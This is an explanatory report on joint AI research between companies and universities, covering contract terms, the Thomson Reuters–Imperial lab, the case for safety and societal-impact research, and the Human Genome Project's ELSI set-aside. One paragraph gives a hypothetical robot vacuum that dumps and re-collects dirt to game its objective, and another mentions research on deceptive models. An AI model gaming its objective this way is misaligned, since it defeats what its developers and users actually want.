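# Ethics, safety and societal impact in joint AI research by companies and universities: the reasons, the mechanisms and the evidence

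## Joint AI research between companies and universities: what is agreed and who decides

Companies and universities do a good deal of artificial intelligence (AI) research together. A company may fund a professor's project, have its scientists co-supervise doctoral students, share data with a department or set up a laboratory on campus. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) counted joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences. Of the 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023, 1,919 (9.3 per cent) had authors from both a company and a university or other non-commercial institution.

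Some of these agreements list ethics, safety or societal impact as research subjects alongside technical advances. Whether this has any effect depends on what the contract says about who chooses the questions, who pays, who owns the results, and whether the company can hold back a paper.

### Forms of agreement

Five forms cover most cases. The table gives common practice, from which individual contracts often depart.

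| Form | Who sets the questions | Who pays | Who owns the results | Can the company delay publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: money with no work owed in return | The researcher, though the company picks whom to support | The company | The university or the researcher | No |
| Sponsored project: a contract for a defined piece of work | Researcher and company, in a written plan | The company | Usually the university; the company gets a licence or the first chance to buy one | Yes, commonly for one to three months |
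| Joint laboratory: shared staff and premises for several years | Directors from both sides, within an agreed programme | Mostly the company; the university adds space, staff and equipment | Whatever the partners negotiate, often according to who did the work | Usually, on terms in the main contract |
| Consortium: several companies supporting one research centre | The centre, with a board on which the companies sit | The companies, through membership fees | Usually the university; each member gets a licence | For a short review, if at all |
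| Publicly co-funded programme | A public agency sets the themes; applicants propose projects | The agency and the company | The partners settle this beforehand, typically each keeping what it produces | Briefly; the agency usually expects open publication |

The delay is meant to protect patent rights. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent generally loses the right to one, so sponsors ask to read drafts first. The same clause also lets a sponsor see embarrassing findings early. What it can do about them depends on the wording, since a right to remove confidential data is much narrower than a right to approve the text. Some companies avoid this problem through arm's-length funding, in which a separate body chooses the recipients and awards the money.

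### Ethics, safety and societal impact as research questions

Safety research is work to make AI systems reliable and prevent them from causing serious harm. It includes evaluation, which means testing what a system does, and alignment, which means getting a system to follow the aims and values its developers intend. Ethics research concerns what the people who build, sell and use these systems ought to do, and why. Societal impact research covers AI's effects on jobs, rights, institutions and groups of people.

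One safety question about a chatbot that gives legal advice is whether it asks for missing information that decides the answer, such as the country or the date, or guesses. Researchers at the Frontier AI Research Lab, which the information company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London launched in May 2026, have built a test of this called InsufficiencyBench (Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, *Publications*). An ethical question is whose moral and political values the chatbot's answers should reflect when one company sells it in many countries. A societal question is who gains from it. At the launch, the lab's director, Alessandra Russo, asked how the productivity gains from AI could reach many regions and professions instead of a few (Langley, 2026, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*).

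A programme can do well on one of these without addressing the others, because they need different evidence and different people. Testing the chatbot requires access to the model and a set of well-made queries. Studying its effect on the pay and training of junior lawyers requires employment records, interviews and probably several years, and a machine-learning group has no particular skill in such research. A chatbot could pass every reliability test and still eliminate the routine work through which junior lawyers learn their trade.

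Progress on one agenda item can also set back another. Researchers at the lab took Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one whose maker publishes its numerical parameters, so that others can retrain it), and adjusted it to be more impartial on contested political questions. They called the result Snowdon. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 per cent, while the score on adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Thomson, the finished model that Thomson Reuters later trained, scored 93.4, so most of the loss could be reversed. The lab's own summary of the method reports a much smaller loss of safety, with refusals of unsafe requests falling by 0.8 percentage points. The size of the loss evidently depends on the test, and a team that measured only neutrality would have missed it.

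### The Thomson Reuters–Imperial lab

Thomson Reuters sells legal, tax and news information to professionals and owns the Reuters news agency. In August 2024 it bought Safe Sign Technologies, Alexander Kardos-Nyheim's start-up for reliable legal AI, and the start-up's team became its Foundational Research group. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes the lab at Imperial as an "academic by-product" of that purchase. Thomson Reuters (2025) announced the lab on 2 December 2025 as a five-year partnership, and it formally launched on 18 May 2026.

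Ntumba, in *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, lists three strands in the lab's research agenda: safety and reliability, more advanced AI capabilities, and the technology's broader effects on society and the economy. The third strand covers economic impact, the future of work and access to justice. The partners also planned from the start to jointly train large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks.

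The lab's director is Russo, a professor of applied computational logic at Imperial. The associate directors are Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who heads AI research at Thomson Reuters and is a visiting professor at Imperial, and Felix Steffek, a professor of law at Cambridge. A steering committee appointed Steffek, but the announcement mentions the committee once and does not name its members.

The partners describe the funding as guaranteed for several years. It is to pay tuition fees and a living stipend for about a dozen doctoral students for 42 months each. Imperial College London's *Join us for a PhD* gives October 2027 as the target for enrolling most of them. Students work with the company's research scientists as well as with Imperial academics, and may get access to Thomson Reuters content that few university groups could otherwise obtain. According to the announcement, Imperial will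 provide computing time on its own high-performance cluster. The partners also promise joint seminars, exchanges of visiting researchers and "open publishing of results".

The lab's first large result is Thomson, a language model for legal, tax and other professional work that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. Silverman, writing for Imperial in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*, says the model rests "in substantial part" on work at the lab, and Kardos-Nyheim names Snowdon as its base. Thomson Reuters (2026), in a release that does not mention Imperial, describes the model as developed in-house and fully owned by the company. The company has put a small version online for academic and non-commercial use. A promise to publish papers openly does not settle who may sell what they describe.

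Neither the two partners' announcements nor the launch report and the lab's pages on staff and doctoral places settle how the three strands rank against each other. They leave out:

- the total sum, who pays it, and the share of money and posts that goes to each strand;
- who sits on the steering committee, and whether the committee, the directors or the company can move money between strands;
- who owns the models and inventions that lab staff produce;
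- whether Thomson Reuters reads papers before submission, and for how long it may hold them;
- what conditions apply to the company's data, for instance when a study finds fault with a Thomson Reuters product;
- what becomes of the doctoral students if the company leaves early.

The power to move money between strands matters most here. The home page of Imperial College London's *Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab* could list all three strands for five years while one of them lost almost all its funding, and an outsider would have no budget line to check.

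Indirect signs so far point towards technical work. Of the six people on Imperial College London's *People* page for the lab, only Steffek is from a field outside computing. Doctoral students join the Department of Computing, and the lab shortlists them mainly on their papers at leading AI conferences, which a labour economist or a sociologist of law would seldom have. Students may collaborate with Steffek, but their supervisors are Russo, Schwarz and a member of the computing department.

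The lab's publication list has seven entries: the Thomson report, the Snowdon method, a written set of values for AI models drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two tests of legal AI, a way to measure what a model forgets during retraining, and a way to make such measurement more efficient. Most concern reliability or values, and so address safety and ethics, but none studies jobs or the economy. InsufficiencyBench comes closest to the third strand, societal impact, since people who cannot afford a lawyer are likely to be the ones who ask a chatbot. The programme that Imperial College London published for the lab's event on 18 November 2026 had much the same balance: value alignment, new methods for customising open-weight models, and AI in law. The lab is about half a year old and most of its students have yet to arrive, so it would be unfair to judge its approach to societal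 impact by the work that came first.

### Two looser arrangements

Google's agreement with Cambridge, which University of Cambridge's *Research underway in the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* dates to 17 October 2023, has two parts. The first is a multi-year framework for research collaboration. According to University of Cambridge's *CHIA announces its first funding partnership*, it "creates the potential" for closer work on shared interests, including climate and AI ethics and safety, but this is not a commitment to any particular study. The second is an unrestricted grant to the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI* describes the grant as money for research and for doctoral students from under-represented groups. Google was the centre's first funding partner.

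The second case is a gift. In December 2026, the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) reported $100,000 from Google for a study of chatbots that people use for companionship and emotional support. A lawyer, a specialist in human-centred design and an AI ethics researcher from Carnegie Mellon University lead the study, which will examine the protections that lawmakers and technology companies have put in place. Google makes chatbots itself, so the terms of its funding matter. The gift is unrestricted, meaning that Google attaches no conditions to its use, although the university presents it as support for a single named project.

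Emily Tseng, the design specialist on that project, also received $25,000 from Microsoft on the same terms. Her lab was one of 18 university groups in the scheme, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). The UW Tech Policy Lab, at the same university, accepts private money only as unrestricted gifts, according to its *TPL 10 Year Report* (2025), which links the lab's funding rules to the autonomy of its research. However, such gifts bring no company data or company scientists, and usually not much money.

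### Why universities sign

In the Thomson project, Chen and colleagues never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 processors at once, which they call a modest cluster. The final training run took three weeks and cost just under $450,000 in processor time. At that rate, Google's gift to the Washington researchers would pay for about five days. The whole development, including staff and legal experts, cost about $40 million. This was relatively cheap because the project started from a model that somebody else had already trained. Silverman contrasts it with the billions spent on the leading models.

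University groups can now study and alter strong open-weight models without asking anyone, but this does not help them study closed models. Chen and colleagues left most proprietary models out of their adversarial tests because those models probably sit behind protective filters that outsiders cannot see, which would have made the comparison unfair. If a company with $40 million to spend meets that obstacle, a university safety group will too, unless the developer gives it access. Data is scarcer than models. Thomson Reuters trained its model on legal and news archives that it owns, and says it has used less than a tenth of them.

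A joint laboratory also lets a university share researchers whom it could not hire outright, because AI companies pay far more than universities can. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Schwarz holds posts at both the university and the company. Shengzhuang Chen, the Imperial lab's first doctoral student, is also a lead research scientist at Thomson Reuters and the first author of the Thomson report.

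How far this dependence shapes the research is harder to establish. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the share of joint papers stayed flat until 2017, peaked around 2020 and had fallen somewhat by 2023, the last year counted. Since 2012, about 80 per cent of joint papers have had an academic as first author, normally the person who does most of the writing, but a company can choose the research question without writing any of the paper. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. On a balanced sample it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, so the two kinds of paper are hard to tell apart, at least by their abstracts and at these two conferences. This may be because companies leave their partners' agendas alone, or because university researchers without company partners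 have come to work on the same things.

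## The argument for putting safety and social impact on the shared agenda

Partners in a joint programme could leave ethics, safety and societal impact to somebody else and get on with the technical work. The case for including these subjects rests on five premises:

1. Harms are cheaper to prevent while people are still designing a technology than after it has spread.
2. Companies hold the systems, data and computing power that researchers need to study those harms.
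3. Universities bring independence, and disciplines that companies lack.
4. The market supplies too little of this research, because its benefits go to everyone and not only to whoever paid for it.
5. Work inside a shared agenda affects technical choices more than separate work does.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still want a separate institute to do the research on safety and social impact. Only premise 5 is a reason to do that research in the same programme as the technical work, and this premise has the least direct evidence.

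### The 2015 open letter

An open letter published on 11 January 2015 was an early statement of the case in AI. It followed a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day it was published, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. The total later passed 11,000.

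*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, argues that once AI techniques work well enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts investment and brings further improvements. Yet the field had so far worked mostly on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust, so that it reliably does what people want, and beneficial to society.

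*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covers labour economics, liability for self-driving cars and the law on autonomous weapons alongside the mathematical checking of software. One of its examples shows why technical and social questions belong together. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. The engineers would have built the machine correctly to the wrong specification, and deciding on the right one means asking what people want.

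Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment is justified even if very capable AI is unlikely to arrive soon, as long as the probability is not negligible. They compared it to insuring a home without expecting a fire.

The letter left open who should do the research and who should pay. On 15 January, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants, which the institute would administer, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. This money came from one rich signatory through a non-profit body, so the letter is better evidence that its signatories agreed on the research than that they supported joint programmes to carry it out.

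### Early prevention and the Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty with premise 1. A technology is easy to change early on, but people do not yet know enough about its social harms to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. The expense of late control supports the premise, but the lack of early knowledge suggests that an early programme may spend its money on the wrong harms.

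Collingridge's answer was to plan for mistakes. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised keeping several technical options open, avoiding large fixed investments and preferring "corrigible" decisions, whose errors can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. In AI, this favours research that is useful whichever harm occurs, such as ways to monitor, withdraw or repair a system. The Imperial lab's method for measuring what a model forgets during retraining is an example, because retraining is a common way to correct a model but can damage things that already worked.

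*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. Control worked fairly well where new technologies did harm in familiar ways, as with air pollutants, and where engineers could build precautions into a limited number of facilities, as in nuclear power. It also seems to have worked for hazardous research, because funders can attach conditions or stop the work. In the 1970s biologists paused the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. The author concedes that some of these successes may have been due to luck.

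Control was slower and more contentious where the cause of the harm had to be discovered, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It was also harder where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, or where the technology was too diffuse to define. The author puts AI in this last group.

Some effects of AI are easier to foresee than others, though. A legal chatbot that invents a statute gives bad legal advice, a familiar harm that testers can look for before launch. Whether the chatbot also deprives junior lawyers of their training depends on what law firms, clients and law schools do next. Premise 1 is therefore stronger for safety research than for societal impact research. Social scientists can still do useful early work by recording pay, hiring and training before the product spreads, because they can't collect that baseline later.

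Waiting for better information is also risky. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when effects spread quickly and trigger others, a late response may fail even if it is well informed. But none of these works compares the cost of early and late prevention for an actual AI system, so the word "cheaper" in premise 1 is still based on analogy with cars, chemicals and power stations.

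### What universities can study without a company

In their *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that industry's AI models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. This matters for safety because some faults, such as toxic language, may become evident only in larger models, as Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*.

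The main objection to premise 2 is that universities have other ways to get access to such models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that outside researchers can study the internal workings of an open-weight model and check the developer's claims. They cannot repeat the training, however, without the original data and code. Developers of closed models offer academics free accounts and credits. If this access is enough, a university can do its safety research without a partner and keep its independence.

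Offers of access are often vague. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten access schemes, six of them from leading AI developers. Nine stated who could apply, but six gave no duration and seven reported nothing about what recipients did with their access. In eight or nine, depending on the coding, the terms did not establish that a researcher could start work without further permission from the university.

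Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team, but the university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, it had sent only an automatic receipt. One applicant's wait is weak evidence about universities in general, but it does show that the obstacle may lie on the university's side, where a joint contract could deal with it in advance.

Researchers can have access to a model without having access to evidence about its effects. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to examine it as separate needs. Credits alone provide only the first. The most useful evidence of societal impact may be records of who uses a product and for what, which stay with the company.

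Companies publish little research of this kind themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 67 company papers on high-risk areas of generative AI (4 per cent of the company total) and 217 academic papers (6 per cent of the academic total). Only 6 company papers and 16 academic ones dealt with behavioural topics, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The University of Washington's study of companion chatbots will partly fill that gap.

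So premise 2 is largely right about who holds the evidence. But a joint programme benefits only if its contract gives its researchers access to the records, including for studies that may embarrass the company.

### Independence and expertise

Dependence on the funder threatens one of the two claims in premise 3 more than the other. A university group that gets its stipends and computing time from a company risks losing them if it annoys the company, and research on company funding in other fields gives reason to take this risk seriously. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that scientific experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commission their work.

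Contracts can protect independence to some extent by guaranteeing the right to publish and letting the university choose the research questions. Permanent academic posts help too. But neither replaces the funding lost when a company declines to renew a grant.

Dependence on company funding does much less harm to researchers' expertise. A labour economist on a company grant, for example, still knows how to measure wages. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of company and academic papers in responsible AI research, their term for work on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. Moral considerations, environmental concerns and ethical consequences appeared less often in the company abstracts. A university can supply expertise on these subjects if the joint programme recruits from the departments that have it, which the Imperial lab has hardly done so far.

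### Research that the market neglects

A company that pays to find out why models give dangerous advice cannot easily keep competitors from using the answer, so it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. This is a standard argument for public research grants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies it to exploratory safety research, which also needs a lot of money before it yields anything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate images.

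On the other hand, much safety research is commercially worthwhile. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorised 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned human feedback and 19 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

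Far fewer papers covered topics with less commercial use. Two were about systems that are safe by design, one was about building deceptive models to study them, and none was specifically about the risks of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on these three topics. Their count leaves out unpublished research and is over two years old, so the gaps may be different now. Still, it suggests that market incentives support research on some topics quite well but leave others neglected.

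A company's place in the supply chain matters too. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider decides how much safety data to train on (n) and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm adds safety training of its own (k), and finally the firms choose how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit, leaving aside the provider's fee, is

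c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the extra cost of accidents when training falls short, and N is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β determines how fast more data reduces the extra cost. When β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves it. The exponent ρ discounts the provider's general data, because a firm's own data suits its product better.

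In Tsoy's model, investing in safety lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Their provider may invest too little, because its investment helps all of them but its fees recover only part of the gain. The model covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophes, and counts harm only by what it costs the companies.

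Thomson Reuters resembles the competing firms more than the provider, since it sells a product to lawyers and built it on someone else's model. It would have good reason to pay for reliability tests even if it weren't working with Imperial, but it has much less reason to find out whether its product deprives junior lawyers of training, because that loss would not appear in its accounts. A joint programme could therefore add the most in research on societal impact, where early work is also hardest to direct.

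Public money could correct the shortfall. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which developers and partner research institutions would propose safety projects, developers would contribute to the ones they liked, and the government would top up the contributions by a formula called quadratic finance. In the formula's usual form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A single contribution of $100,000 attracts no top-up, while four contributions of $25,000 bring the total to $400,000. This rewards research that several companies want, but it would do nothing for a topic that none of them wants or for a laboratory with a single corporate backer.

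### Inside the programme or outside it

The argument for premise 5 rests partly on timing, since a study that appears after a product's launch comes too late to affect the design. It also rests on the claim in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) that no single person or organisation has all the knowledge needed to act on a moral concern about a technology. For instance, engineers who know what they could change need other people to tell them who would get hurt.

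Snowdon, the Imperial lab's politically neutral model, is a small example in support of this argument, because one team tested both neutrality and safety and so caught the loss. However, both tests were technical, so the example gives less reason to think that a sociologist's findings on employment would change how engineers train a model.

Ahmed and colleagues offer indirect evidence that responsible AI research done outside joint programmes has little effect on companies. In a data set of more than 32 million patent citations, company patents seldom cited responsible AI research. But patents are an imperfect record of how engineers make decisions, and the analysis did not compare separate research with research inside joint programmes.

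Researchers who work closely with engineers, and share a budget and co-authors with a product team, may stop asking whether anyone should build the product and ask only how to improve it. Genus and Stirling see this danger in "responsible innovation", an approach that European and American funders have adopted for several technologies. It can lead people to focus more on carrying out an existing plan than on choosing between plans.

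One reply is that insiders are well placed to influence the choice of training data or the timing of a release, while independent critics can question the project itself. This works only if enough critics remain independent, and in a small field a well-funded joint programme may hire the people who would otherwise have criticised it. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for decisions within a project, but much less so for the decision to have the project at all.

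### Why companies agree

If the benefits go to everyone, it may seem odd that companies pay for any of this. They have several reasons of their own.

Reputation is one reason to work on safety. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety record to attract customers and staff, and safety research also makes a damaging accident less likely. Public acceptance of AI as a whole matters too. Just Capital surveyed the American public, investors and corporate leaders for *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern*, and all three groups gave priority to safety and security. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and they may still buy the cheaper or faster product.

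Companies also prepare for regulation. A US bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, according to the reference list of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets requirements for external access to models. A company whose academic partners regularly test its models has less to learn when such rules arrive.

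A company needs to do some research of its own to use other people's. Economists call the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". Ahmed and colleagues argue that companies develop it by publishing and by presenting at conferences, where their scientists learn from others in the field. A joint programme gives company scientists this contact more or less continuously, since they supervise students and read drafts.

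The remaining reason is recruitment, and here there is a sizeable study.

### Ahmed and Jia's study of AI principles

Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, started by observing that AI scientists were scarce and that many cared about responsible AI. If scientists can bargain for more than money, the companies that most need them should be the most willing to make public commitments.

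Six research assistants searched the web for official AI principles in English from 8,734 firms. The sample consisted of 1,826 firms with a US patent in AI and others that had placed at least five AI job adverts in 2019. The assistants found principles at 125 firms, or 1.4 per cent. The texts were much alike, with privacy, transparency, fairness and bias as the main themes.

Ahmed and Jia then matched the firms to job adverts, patents and scientific papers. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for size, revenue, research spending and industry. The regressions cover only the 496 firms with data on research spending. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed.

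| One unit more of | Change in the odds of having AI principles | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI scientists with a PhD | 22% higher | 0.004 |
| Demand for deep-learning scientists with a PhD | 22% higher | 0.016 |
| Demand for other AI scientists with a PhD | 6% higher | 0.576 |
| Papers written with university researchers | 28% higher | below 0.001 |
| Recruits from universities strong in responsible AI research | 19% higher | 0.083 |
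| AI patents | Almost none | 0.700 |

Scientists were scarcest in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, so the difference between the second and third rows fits the bargaining explanation. The result for patents also fits. Inventors face many of the same ethical problems as research scientists, but Ahmed and Jia say inventors do not campaign for responsible AI as the scientists do.

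The effects are smaller than they look because few firms had principles. In the wider sample of 1,828 firms for which the paper gives summary statistics, the share was 4.65 per cent. For a firm with that chance of having principles, a 22 per cent increase in the odds would raise the chance to about 5.6 per cent. It is also unclear what one unit of demand for scientists means. The paper describes this measure as an average of logged advert counts, but its highest value, 17.1, would then mean about 27 million adverts at a single firm.

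The result for university collaboration is the most relevant one for joint programmes, but it is based on joint papers on any subject, and the regression does not control for the firm's total number of publications. Companies with big research departments may simply have more joint papers and more published principles.

Publishing principles also costs a company little. Ahmed and Jia did not examine whether the 125 firms behaved any differently afterwards, and they acknowledge that unobserved factors could explain the pattern. Their study makes recruitment a credible motive for public commitments, but it does not show how much a company will spend to honour one. The motive would weaken if AI scientists became easier to find.

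### Self-interest and results

A company can change its conduct for selfish reasons, so selfish motives alone do not prove ethics washing, although critics sometimes treat them as proof. Ethics washing means using ethics activity to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. James Watson, the first head of the US Human Genome Project, spoke of its ethics research partly as a way to deflect criticism, but we cannot judge the researchers' findings from his motive.

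A better test is additionality, the difference between what researchers studied with a programme and what they would have studied without it. Programmes with less respectable motives sometimes add more by this measure. A company that wants to look responsible may pay for a study of employment that it would otherwise never have considered, while one that needs reliable products would probably have paid for reliability research anyway. But the company may drop the employment study when public attention moves on, whereas the need for reliable products will continue. Knowing the motive therefore helps to predict which parts of an agenda will be cut first when money is short.

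### One heading or two

Russell and colleagues listed economics, ethics and software verification together, and many programmes still do something similar. People disagree about whether safety and ethics should share a heading and a budget.

Research on safety and research on social impact have partly different origins. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* traces alignment and evaluation work to philosophical writing on existential risk, which emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events. Much responsible AI research concerns discrimination, privacy violations and other harms from systems already in use. People from the two traditions can disagree about which problems to fund next, even when they agree that both kinds exist.

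Those who favour putting safety and social impact under one heading can cite the vacuum cleaner example to argue that engineers cannot make a system safe without deciding what it should do. A single heading also suits research that belongs to both fields, such as testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress.

The objection is mainly about money. Under a single budget, a company can spend everything on reliability and truthfully report that it supports "responsible AI". Social research is likely to lose funding because reliability tests are quicker, improve products and suit the leading AI conferences. Safety researchers similarly worry that their least commercial topics, such as deceptive models or interacting AI systems, could lose funding to tests of today's chatbots, which also count as safety research.

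A common agenda with separate budget lines addresses most of these concerns. Teams could still apply to both lines for work that spans both. Outsiders could also see if either line was shrinking, which they cannot do at the Imperial lab.

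## Reserving part of the budget: the Human Genome Project and its successors

Genetics research has had a separate budget line of this kind for more than thirty years. The US Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first federal science programme to spend a fixed share of its budget on research into its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Such a share is usually called a set-aside.

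### From 3 to 5 per cent

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, ran the project with the Department of Energy. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led the NIH side. At the press conference on his appointment in October 1988, he surprised people by promising to spend part of the budget on the project's effects on society. Hanna (1995), a consultant on science and health policy, quotes him as saying that dilemmas about the privacy of DNA already existed and that people were afraid of genetic knowledge. They had some reason for this fear. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, recall that eugenics had supplied the rationale for mass sterilisation in the United States and inspired the Holocaust.

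NIH first reserved 3 per cent of its genome budget for ethics research and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy had no such plan until Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then committed 3 per cent. According to Hanna, Watson warned the department that if it did not pay for ethics research, "Congress will chop your head off". In June 1993 Congress required the NIH genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues, including patents.

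By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the centre, by then renamed the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), had spent more than $58 million on ELSI, and the Department of Energy had spent about $18.2 million. These figures come from NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), which counted over 190 research and education projects at the institute and over 95 at the department. The department closed its programme after the first genome sequence was complete. The institute's programme continues and had about $22 million in 2020.

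Most of the money funded competitive grants. A lawyer or ethicist at a university proposed a study, a panel of outside experts judged it, and then the institute's advisory council reviewed it. Staff could also invite proposals on topics they thought urgent. The set-aside guaranteed the total funding, while applicants, reviewers and staff shaped the choice of topics. A small working group of outside experts also advised both agencies and drafted policy proposals, for instance on genetic information and health insurance.

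### The ELSI hypothesis

The set-aside rested on what Dolan and colleagues call the "ELSI hypothesis", the idea that reserving money inside the Genome Project was the best way to produce informed science policy for it. The main alternative was an independent commission, such as the President's Commission that had reported on gene therapy and genetic screening in the early 1980s. Nobody tried both on the genome, so the claim that the set-aside was better is untested. It is easier to find out whether the set-aside created a field of research, affected law and policy, or changed genome research.

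Insiders wrote much of the evidence. The two agencies' advisory councils set up the panel behind the 2000 review. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen look back on a programme they directed. Dolan and colleagues include members of a centre the programme funds. All of them report failures as well as successes, but they had reason to think the work worthwhile.

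**The set-aside created a new field.** Dolan and colleagues found almost no earlier literature on the social impact of new technologies, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. According to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics. It is hard to see who else would have paid for research on this scale.

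The money also shaped the field. The 2000 review found too few economists, anthropologists and moral philosophers among the grant holders, and suggested that NIH's long standard application form suited surveys and clinical studies better than legal or philosophical analysis. Although genetic discrimination had been one of the main worries from the start, the review found that after ten years there was still no well-designed study of how often it happened. Some bioethicists also feared that ELSI grants would draw scholars away from more pressing problems in medicine, a loss that counts of ELSI publications would not show.

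**Law and policy.** The programme's effect on law and policy is real but harder to measure. One of the clearest cases concerns cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease. When a test for carriers of the gene became available, the ELSI programme invited proposals in 1991 for studies of how doctors should offer it. Hanna thought these studies would contribute little to policy because they came too late. Congress's research office had published its report on the subject in August 1992, and by early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate and much of the debate had died down. But Boyer and McEwen report that the results supplied the basis for an NIH conference in 1997, and that two medical associations then based their practice guidelines on the conference's recommendations.

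According to NHGRI's 2000 review, a model Genetic Privacy Act, drafted with Department of Energy money, had a direct effect on state legislatures. Dolan and colleagues also cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts what health insurers and employers may do with genetic information. They say that ELSI findings also informed a government report that became evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. These causal chains are long, and many other people had campaigned for the 2008 act, which came 18 years after the programme began. Michael Yesley, a participant in the programme, was more critical. As Zwart and colleagues summarise his argument, ELSI researchers wrote mostly for other academics and had little or no influence on policy, and an advisory committee would have done much better.

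Hanna attributed the problem to the programme's design, which gave it no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. At a hearing in 1991, a congressman asked NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, what would happen if an ELSI group recommended a new law. She said the proposal would go to the Department of Health and Human Services and perhaps on to the White House, though Congress could read it too.

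The programme was also slow to study commercial interests. Hanna found only one early grant on how the Genome Project was affecting science itself, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of relations between universities and industry in genetics. Meanwhile, Watson and Healy clashed over patents on genetic material and possible conflicts of interest among genome officials, which contributed to Watson's resignation. The Department of Energy did fund influential legal research on patents, but Boyer and McEwen concede that the NIH programme had little influence on the subject until after 2004.

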